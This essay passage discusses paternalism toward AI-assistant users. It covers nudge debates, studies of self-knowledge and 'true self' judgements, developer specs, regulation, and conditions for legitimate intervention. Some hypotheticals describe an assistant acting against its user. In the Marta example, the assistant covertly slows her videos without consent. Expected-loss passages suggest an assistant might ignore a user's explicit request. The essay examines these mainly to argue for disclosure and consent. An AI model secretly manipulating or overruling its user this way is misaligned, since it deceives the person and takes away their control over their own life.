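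If her word is only evidence, the assistant should still treat the ironing as a default, and might send the sheets out anyway or keep urging her to stop. If her word has authority, it should leave the sheets alone, though it could tell her once why it thinks she would be happier without the chore. Her authority determines what the assistant does but not whether ironing is one of her values, since people are entitled to keep habits they don't much care about.

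### "As judged by themselves"

Economists have debated these two claims in discussing *nudges*, which steer people towards an option without removing the others. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) makes the evidence claim that the aim is welfare and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. The economist Robert Sugden prefers the authority claim. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) thinks the phrase most naturally means respecting each person's judgement about their own welfare, whether or not one agrees with it.

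Often the two claims agree. One of Sunstein's examples is a heart patient who wants to take his medicine, sometimes forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. In another, Mary's health insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap plan with limited cover, and she is content. She would have been just as content if it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover. Her approval afterwards therefore can't show which plan to choose, and Sunstein concludes that in such a case someone has to look into her welfare directly.

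Sugden doubts that such approval is stable. A patient might agree to an operation because the doctor stressed its benefits, then read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused.

### Is there a rational self inside?

Thaler and Sunstein suggest that people's true judgements are the ones they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This is a form of hypothetical endorsement. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this view treats a person as a rational self trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

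They imagine a man, Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits of attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not determine which option is worth more to him. He also feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front, and he can follow it without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. If rationality required him to pick one option and stick to it, his pick could be arbitrary and would reveal nothing about Joe.

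Infante and colleagues also find no support for the inner self in psychology. Attention explains why Joe chooses whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front, and calling one of these choices an error adds nothing to the explanation. Dividing the mind into a fast system 1 and a slow system 2 doesn't support the idea either. If system 2 evolved later to help system 1 with difficult problems, there is no reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

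Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when selling it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but nothing shows which figure is wrong. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity, because the tariffs can be ranked by price without knowing anyone's tastes. An assistant could therefore change a user's tariff much more confidently than it could replace their cake with fruit.

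The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that *purified preferences*, the ones left after correcting a person's errors, don't require an inner self. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. For Hausman, these facts are enough to show that fruit serves what matters most to Joe, and Joe himself can confirm or dispute that account.

In their rejoinder, *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe a Joe who also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which Joe is his true self runs into the same problem, because his answer may depend on where he is when he gives it.

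The rejoinder is convincing about this Joe. It would be less convincing about someone who wished they could resist the cake even while standing in front of it, since their judgement would favour fruit both there and at the mirror. An assistant that knows only about the regret at the mirror can't tell which kind of person it is dealing with.

Defenders of purified preferences have since found another way to avoid assuming an inner self. They take everything a person wants, believes and intends, and look for the smallest change that would make these attitudes consistent, without assuming that any process in the person's mind would produce it. This appeals to *structural rationality*, which concerns how attitudes fit together, not how people arrive at them. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires taking the fruit, and intends to take the cake. He would become consistent if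 he intended to take the fruit instead, or if he stopped intending to stay healthy. Each is a single change, so the defenders break the tie by using the widely shared belief that health is good for people.

This answers the charge of bad psychology, but the tie-breaker isn't Joe's own judgement. The defence also treats purified preferences only as evidence of what is good for him, so it gives an assistant no authority to overrule him.

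### Protecting options or following desires

Sugden's *opportunity criterion*, as Thoma (2020) describes it in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, counts people as better off whenever they gain options without losing any. By this criterion, a cafeteria that adds fruit to a counter of cakes makes its customers better off. If it replaces the cakes with fruit, the criterion doesn't determine whether they are better or worse off. Because the criterion never ranks cake against fruit, Sugden doesn't have to work out which is better for Joe, and Joe's inconsistency doesn't matter.

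Sugden's *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010) bases a related idea of opportunity on seeing people as responsible rather than rational agents. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he replies to critics of his 2018 book and maintains that opportunity comes before welfare. Infante and colleagues add that people who know their choices depend on context might still want those acting for them to respect those choices. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but argues that it takes too little from psychology.

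The criterion gives an assistant a good reason not to hide or remove options, but it helps less with everyday decisions. An assistant that keeps both tea and coffee in the cupboard still has to decide which to make. The criterion is also hard to apply when a smoker asks the assistant to lock up the cigarettes, because offering the lock adds an option but using it removes one.

Thoma thinks economists can still rank options while deferring to people. She points out that they can defer without assuming that people are right about what is good for them. Their reason can be the value of autonomy, modesty about how well anyone knows what is good for someone else, or the need to justify policies to those who live under them.

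She agrees that a complete set of purified preferences won't work. If such preferences were real mental states, every inconsistent choice would go against the person's own better judgement, which is implausible for many inconsistent choices between gambles. If they are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. The idea of a fully informed adviser raises the same problem.

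Thoma starts instead from *direct desires*, such as wanting something tasty or healthy. People combine these into a preference only when they have to choose. On this basis, she defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule of following a person's unambiguous choices. If Joe always takes fruit over cheese, his desires presumably favour fruit. If his choice between fruit and cake depends on the display, his desires may be too imprecise to rank them, and an assistant should accept that there is no ranking to find. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), she similarly suggests that people's evaluations often concern particular aspects of an option rather than the whole option. An assistant might therefore learn more by asking the woman what she likes about ironing than by asking whether she values it.

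This approach does allow for correcting people who misunderstand their options, such as the woman if she irons her sheets only because she wrongly believes it makes them last longer. Thoma admits to a worry about why we should defer to people when they are wrong about what is good for them but not when they are wrong about how to get it.

An assistant can usually avoid the problem by telling her the facts and letting her decide. Sunstein says that even a satnav is paternalistic, because it is supposed to be better than the driver at working out how to reach the destination. Sugden replies that every hired mechanic and chef would then be paternalistic too. The woman should be able to ignore the assistant's advice about sheets, just as drivers can ignore a satnav.

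### How well people know themselves

People's statements are weaker evidence when they are inaccurate, though this doesn't reduce people's authority. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one furthest to the right and only 12% chose the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

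Newell and Shanks argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced their choice. People who inspect the pairs from left to right and find no difference may favour whichever they looked at last. Position would then matter only because it set the order of the comparisons. So the shopper study is good evidence that people overlook some of what influences them, but it doesn't show that they are ignorant of their reasons. It also concerns a choice that people had almost no basis for making.

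People predict their future tastes moderately well. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), discussed by Infante and colleagues, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. When the snack was due in the late afternoon, 78% of those choosing while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those choosing just after lunch. When it was due after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. The workers correctly expected to want different things when hungry, but their hunger when choosing also influenced them.

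Social pressure changes what people say even when they answer anonymously. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson tested this with 2,516 Americans. Some answered sensitive questions directly and in private on a computer. Others reported only how many statements in a list were true of them, so nobody could tell which ones. The second method produced 65% more reports of a non-heterosexual identity and 67% more disapproval of having an openly gay manager. People had apparently hidden both their sexuality and their prejudices. They may be even more guarded with an assistant that knows their name and keeps a record.

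The wording of a question can also push people toward an answer. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. But his question began by telling them that many people believe they have one, which Sugden calls a classic nudge. Sugden also notes that the question was easy to say yes to, because it covered issues of any size in any area of life.

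He suggests counting how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as the "panic buttons" that let online gamblers lock their own accounts for a fixed period. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. The contrast with 70% is large but hard to interpret, since most gamblers may have no problem with gambling. In the phone experiment described earlier, most participants kept using time limits after the researchers showed them how.

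### When asking is worth it

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a person values a habit. Removing a habit they value would do them 10 units of harm, keeping one they don't want would do 4, and interrupting them to ask would do 1.

| What the assistant does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Removes the habit | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Keeps the habit | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Asks, if answers are always right | 1 |
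| Asks, if answers are wrong one time in ten | 1 + 0.1 × (7 + 1.2) = 1.82 |

Asking is slightly better than keeping the habit if every answer is right, but clearly worse if one in ten is wrong. Here, asking is worth the interruption only if fewer than about one answer in 41 is wrong.

Asking is more useful when the assistant is less sure what to do. If the person's answers are always right, asking is the best policy whenever the chance that the person values the habit is between 0.10 and 0.75. If one answer in ten is wrong, that range shrinks to about 0.15 to 0.57.

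One answer may also guide many decisions. If the losses of 10 and 4 recur every week but the assistant asks only once, asking is better from the third week on, even if one answer in ten is wrong. At that error rate, asking has an expected loss of 1 at the start plus 0.82 a week, against 1.2 a week for keeping the habit.

The expected loss from asking once also depends on who answers wrongly. It is 1.12, and asking once is still the best choice, if the only mistakes come from people who don't want the habit but defend it one time in ten. The loss rises to 1.70 if the only mistakes come from people who value the habit but disown it one time in ten, perhaps out of shame.

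The evidence claim and the authority claim conflict again when answers are less reliable. If one answer in five is wrong, there is still a 37% chance that a person who says "get rid of it" values the habit. Removing the habit then has an expected loss of 3.7, compared with 2.5 for keeping it. On the evidence alone, the assistant should ignore the request, and asking would be pointless because the assistant would keep the habit whatever the person said.

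This calculation treats overruling someone as harmless in itself. If being overruled does the person more than about 1.2 in harm, the assistant should do as they say. Someone who believes more strongly in the person's authority would refuse to assign that harm a number, and would remove the habit because the person asked.

### The evening self and the morning self

Suppose a man asks his assistant at eleven at night to wake him at six for a run, then at six tells it to let him sleep. Both instructions are his, so his authority doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow.

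Sunstein describes such conflicts as between a *planner*, who takes the long view, and a *doer*, who acts in the moment. He supports helping the planner when the person welcomes the help both beforehand and afterwards. That works for a runner who is grateful by nine o'clock, but not for one who thinks the plan is silly every morning and makes it again every night. Each self leaves the other with the unpleasant part, either getting up in the morning or being disappointed in the evening.

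The assistant can ask what has changed. If the man has a fever or was up at three with a sick child, he knows something in the morning that he didn't know the night before, and the assistant should follow the later instruction. If he is merely tired, he probably expected that the night before.

He could also decide on a quiet Saturday afternoon how hard the assistant should push, for example whether it should call him once more after ten minutes. Infante and colleagues could object that the man who decides on Saturday is only one more Joe in one more context. But if he leaves the arrangement in place for months when he could cancel it at any hour, it has more support than either of his conflicting instructions.

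One self should not be able to bind the other indefinitely. A panic button that locks a gambling account lets the evening self restrain the morning self, but only for a week. When the assistant can't tell which instruction to follow, it can again risk the mistake that is easier to undo. The man can make up a missed run tomorrow, but he may never recover savings he bets at midnight.

### People who cannot readily speak for themselves

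Sometimes a person can't say what they want. Infante and colleagues consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about health risks are inconsistent. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose adjusting such answers for known biases until they fit the standard theory of rational choice. Infante and colleagues call this *regularisation* and compare it to assigning a single home address to someone with two homes because an economic model requires one. They think it can be a reasonable way to reach a decision, provided the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred. An assistant in the doctor's position should likewise tell the family which parts of its recommendation came from the patient's answers and which from the adjustments.

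A person with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may know exactly what they want but need half an hour and a set of picture cards to express it. Their answer has as much authority as anyone else's. But an assistant that weighed the burden of asking as in the table would consult people less often when they found it harder to reply. It should instead look for easier ways to ask, and accept longer interruptions than it would for someone who can answer in a word.

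Young children can say what they want, but their wishes have less authority. Infante and colleagues point out that a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate isn't correcting a mistake, because the child does enjoy it. The parent is acting as a guardian, and the child's wish is still good evidence of what will please the child.

Dementia can set a person's earlier wishes against their present ones in a way the person can no longer resolve. Suppose a woman who was a vegetarian for forty years now reaches for the sausages on her neighbour's plate. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that wishes people formed while competent keep their authority. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice the interests of the person as they are now. An assistant planning the woman's meals could ask her family why she gave up meat. If she only wanted to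 lower her cholesterol, an occasional sausage doesn't go against anything she cared about. If she thought killing animals was wrong, the assistant could try vegetarian sausages and see whether she enjoys them.

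## Who may draw the line

An assistant that asks a family why their mother gave up meat relies on other people to say what she cared about. People also make such judgements about others who can speak for themselves. Developers write rules about which habits a model should support, and legislators decide which features of an app are addictive. Experiments suggest that when people judge what a stranger is like deep down, they tend to attribute their own values to that stranger.

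### The good true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people about others' *true selves*, the deepest, most essential part of who someone is. In their first study, 130 participants read short stories about a person whose behavior had changed. Some changes were morally good, some were bad, and some were neutral, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from other people, or from neither. They attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones.

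Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans and got the same result, though the effect was about half as large. Participants traced 68% of good changes to the true self, 54% of bad changes and 36% of neutral ones. In a story about alcoholism, 65% saw the true self in a change for the better and 35% in a change for the worse. The pattern has exceptions, such as a story about a boss in which 44% saw the true self in the change for the better and 59% in the change for the worse.

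The second study tested whether the answer depends on the observer's politics. Some of the people in its stories moved in a direction that liberals tend to favour, for example from sexism to treating women as equals. Others moved in a conservative direction, for example from atheism to religion. Participants rated how far each change was the person's true self emerging. In the replication, the average ratings on a nine-point scale were:

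| | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservative participants | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect was much stronger than in the original study of 201 people. If a developer asked a panel of such observers which changes were authentic, the answer would depend on the panel's political makeup. With these averages, a panel of liberals and conservatives would favour the liberal changes if more than about 46% of its members were liberal, and the conservative changes otherwise.

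The participants knew almost nothing about the people in the stories, so they had to rely mostly on their own morals. An assistant with months of records would know more. But observers' moral views affect their answers even when they know both sides of a person's conflict. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, describes a study about a man who believes homosexuality is wrong but desires other men. Liberals were more likely to see the desire as part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way. He is in the same position as the ashamed man from the discussion of second-order desires, and two observers with the same facts would give his assistant opposite advice.

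Recruiting observers from more countries probably wouldn't help. De Freitas and colleagues found a similar preference for good changes in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of other people. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) note in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that observers' moral judgements affect what they think a person values, as well as what they think the person's true self is.

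### Developers

A developer can't avoid drawing some line, because a model without instructions about dependence will still respond to dependent users somehow. Developers also know their models well and are responsible for them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should consider the user's goals and unstated standards as well as the literal request. Claude should also respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life, while giving weight to their long-term flourishing.

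Reliance on Claude is acceptable when it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it unless they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other support too. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want, and would have it ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

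These instructions are hard to combine. Suppose a user has talked to Claude until one in the morning every night this week and hasn't mentioned it as a problem. To judge whether they would endorse this on reflection, Claude has to assume something about what they really want. The standard doesn't specify how long the person should reflect or what they should know. Askell and colleagues suggest drawing on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it means to be good for someone. People generally disapprove of both enabling unhealthy patterns and moralising, but that doesn't settle whether Claude would be enabling the user by saying nothing or moralising by bringing it up.

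OpenAI gives more weight to instructions. In March 2026, its *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a chain of command in which models follow instructions by rank and do not pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. The company wants to protect people's autonomy and their intellectual freedom, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had already named as a commitment. Under this approach, a model would normally leave the late-night user alone unless they asked for help. The two companies are closer on emotional dependence, because OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2025 to discourage models from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on them.

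The main objection to letting developers draw the line is that they have a stake in where it falls. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. They say they want it to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good, not out of compulsion. That commitment may well be sincere, but it still leaves a company that earns money from use to decide which use is healthy.

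Anthropic's customers also have a stake. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict its behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it only within the limits those businesses set. Businesses can't remove some protections for users, however. Askell and colleagues say that if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should generally comply, as it should with any such instruction that plausibly has a legitimate business reason. The owner of a video app might tell Claude not to discuss screen time. Claude would have to decide whether that was an ordinary business decision or a way of working against the user.

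Developers can also change the rules. Askell and colleagues expect their document to change in important ways, and OpenAI has revised its document substantially since 2024, partly in response to public feedback. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, objects that no level of authority ranks above the company's own to guard the system. It also warns that a fine public document would be "cold comfort" if the company's internal models followed a different one that put the company's interests first. Publishing the rules helps by letting outsiders criticise them, but it gives users no power to change them.

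### States

Elected legislators have a mandate that companies lack, and any government can impose the same limits on every competitor, so no firm loses customers by acting first. Regulators have mostly looked for compulsive use by checking hours of use and product features, which they can do without knowing what each user values.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when someone showed signs of addiction.

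In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings.

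California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder at least every three hours when the operator knows the user is a minor. The reminder must suggest a break and state that the chatbot isn't human.

| Measure | What it treats as a sign or source of compulsion | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| China's draft rules | two hours of continuous use; signs of emotional dependence | whether to carry on after a reminder |
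| The EU's preliminary finding on TikTok | features that keep people scrolling; minors' use at night; frequent opening of the app | what to watch, and whether to seek out more |
| California's chatbot law | long conversations by minors | whether to carry on; adults get no required break reminders |

Limits on session length are crude. Someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes five times a day would never reach a two-hour limit, while someone who spends one long evening a month planning a novel with it would. Rules about features are easier to defend because they do less harm when they are wrong. If a regulator bans autoplay, someone who values the next video only has to press a button, and someone who never decided to keep watching gets a chance to stop.

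Courts can consider one person at a time. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Unlike a general rule about hours of use, a trial lets a jury hear evidence about a particular person's life and lets both sides challenge it. But a jury decides years after the harm, while an assistant has to decide as the person is using it.

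A more serious worry is that a state could use the power to classify for other purposes. Under the Chinese draft, a provider would have to monitor users' feelings to measure their dependence, and the resulting records would be useful to an employer or the police. The draft also called for training data that conformed to "core socialist values", so the same authority would define both addiction and acceptable values. A government that disliked a religious movement could describe its members' daily prayers as compulsive. This could happen in democracies too, since the true-self experiments suggest that voters would more readily see compulsion in habits they disapprove of.

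### Communities and publics

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those norms. It argues that preferences are too changeable and dependent on context to be the assistant's target. The paper expects many AI systems with different roles, and so many sets of norms.

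Whether an AI should interfere can depend on the role the user has chosen for it. A librarian who hands over a tenth crime novel doesn't ask whether the reader would be better off with fewer, but a running coach who never mentioned missed sessions would be doing a bad job. Neither has to know the client's true values, because the client knows what each role involves and chooses it. An AI coach could likewise bring up late-night scrolling, while an AI librarian could leave it alone.

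Nobody has agreed on the role of an assistant that handles a person's shopping, messages and health. It may act as both librarian and coach within five minutes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that such a system should follow the normative ideal of a good assistant, but people who disagree about paternalism will disagree about that ideal. Negotiated norms can also go against a minority. A community that condemned homosexuality might agree, after a fair vote, that a good assistant helps men suppress homosexual desires. The proposal needs protections that no vote can remove, and those protections can't come from the same vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda and don't claim that its argument is decisive.

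*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the institutions around the AI. A person wants meaningful connection, which a recommender system records as engagement, the company reports as daily active users, and the market prices as quarterly revenue. By then nobody in the chain can tell connection from compulsive scrolling. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to share *thick models of value*, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things they care about. Such a model would limit what can count as a value, and so could exclude passing fads and addictions. An assistant asked about health might find out that the user wanted vitality and joy, not simply a longer life.

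The diagnosis is persuasive, but the proposal needs an outside judgement, as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does when it excludes choices made in bad conditions. Whoever decides what the model will accept as a value has already drawn the line. Edelman and colleagues suggest using what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, as a guide. That works for those examples, but the true-self experiments show what happens when people disagree, and most people might not recognise the appeal of a solitary hobby that takes up every evening. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

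Another way to involve the public is to ask what rules people want. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants cast about 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements, so the average person voted on about one in thirty. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles with broad support. About half of the ideas in the public's version also appeared in the company's own. The exercise shows that public input can be used to train a model, although the company still chose the method and decided whether to use the result. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could find only one participatory effort of this kind, which they describe as limited to US citizens.

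Their own study shows that there may be little agreement to find. They analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who had described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% asked for it. Most of the other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some asked for sources, some for expert opinion and some for unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human an AI should seem.

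These figures are approximate. The answers averaged 40 words, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Someone who left out autonomy may not have thought of it. Many respondents distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do if asked, which is the most useful finding for drawing the line. It suggests that a public process could set the defaults, such as how an assistant treats late-night scrolling before it knows anything about the user, and each user could then change them.

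### An AI deciding alone

Letting an AI system classify these tendencies by itself would be wrong in several ways, even if it could do so better than any developer, legislature or public vote.

People have authority over their own lives even when they aren't the best judges of them, so an AI doesn't gain that authority by judging more accurately. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that someone with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree, because they can do as they like only while the master permits it. A user whose assistant decides which of their wishes to take seriously is in a similar position, even if the assistant always decides correctly.

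In practice, nobody could confirm that the system was accurate, because behaviour alone can't separate values from defaults and there is nothing else to check its answers against. Its users' later satisfaction wouldn't confirm it either, because the system could have changed what satisfies them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to support human oversight for a similar reason. Training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them.

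A single system would also repeat its mistakes. If it made one judgement about each of 100 million people and was right 99% of the time, it would be wrong about a million of them. Those errors would probably affect the same kinds of people, such as those whose religious practice was rare in its training data, and each of them would get the same answer wherever they asked. Friends make mistakes too, but different friends make different ones, and many of the people they misjudge have other friends to ask.

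An assistant still has to make many small judgements, and it can't ask about each one, such as whether the user really values the blue mug. So the objection to an AI drawing lines must apply only to lines that matter and that the person can't see or move.

### Conditions for legitimacy

Suppose Marta scrolls through short videos from eleven until one most nights. Her assistant concludes that this is compulsive and, without telling her, makes the videos load a little more slowly after midnight. She gets bored and puts the phone down at twenty past twelve. After a month she is sleeping better, which she attributes to her new mattress.

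The assistant may well have been right, and Marta has gained 40 minutes of sleep a night, but it did not have her consent. When she installed it, she accepted terms that mentioned "supporting your wellbeing", but few people would take that to cover tampering with their videos. If she had told it one Saturday to do whatever it took to get her to bed, slowing down her videos would have been within her instructions, and it would hardly matter that she had forgotten them.

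Disclosure matters for accuracy as well as courtesy. Perhaps the videos come from Marta's sister in Melbourne, where it is mid-morning, and the two trade clips and comments. Marta could have told the assistant this in a sentence, but she has no reason to because she blames the network.

Once she knows, she needs a right to contest the decision. This is difficult because an addicted person may also insist that nothing is wrong. If the assistant treats her objection as a symptom, she can't contest anything, but if it gives way at once, it may be responding to the craving. A reasonable compromise is to let an objection at midnight restore normal speed for that night, and let one at breakfast end the arrangement. She should also be able to delete the label "compulsive" from her record so that it doesn't reach an insurer or another app.

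The slow loading does well on *reversibility* because the assistant can undo it in a second, but its effects are harder to undo. If Marta's sister gives up sending clips because Marta has stopped replying, restoring the speed won't make her start again. The longer an intervention runs, the less reversible it becomes, so it should expire unless Marta renews it.

The assistant should also need stronger grounds when only the person is affected. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is a good reason to argue with them but not a sufficient reason to coerce them. If Marta drives a school bus at six in the morning, her sleep affects other people, and the assistant could reasonably press her harder about it, though it could still start by telling her. If she works from home and starts at ten, her tiredness is mostly her own business.

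The last condition is that nobody should *profit from the classification*. The assistant would fail this condition if its maker also sold a sleep programme, or if a rival video app paid to have Marta's favourite one slowed down. The opposite bias is more likely in practice, because a company that earns money from conversations has a reason to call Marta's scrolling an addiction and her two hours a night with its own chatbot a friendship. No commercial developer could meet the condition literally, since a reputation for helping people sleep is also worth money. Under a weaker, workable version, whoever gains from one answer shouldn't be the only one who can give it, and outside auditors should be able to compare how a company classifies use of its own products and use of its competitors'.

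Marta's assistant could have met all these conditions by telling her at breakfast that she had been up until one on 19 of the past 30 nights, asking whether she minded, and offering to slow the videos for two weeks. Some people who would have been glad of the extra sleep would refuse. Suppose that out of 100 users like her, 70 would be better off with slower videos and 30 have a reason to stay up. If 40 of the 70 accept the offer and none of the 30 do, asking helps 40 people and harms nobody, while slowing the videos without telling them helps 70 and harms 30. Assuming everyone who is helped gains the same amount, slowing the videos without telling them does more good overall whenever each of the 30 loses less than that amount.

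A few slow videos might do less harm than that, so secrecy would sometimes be the better choice if only results mattered. In those cases, the reason to tell Marta is her right to decide how she spends her evenings, and respecting that right means accepting that some users will sleep worse.
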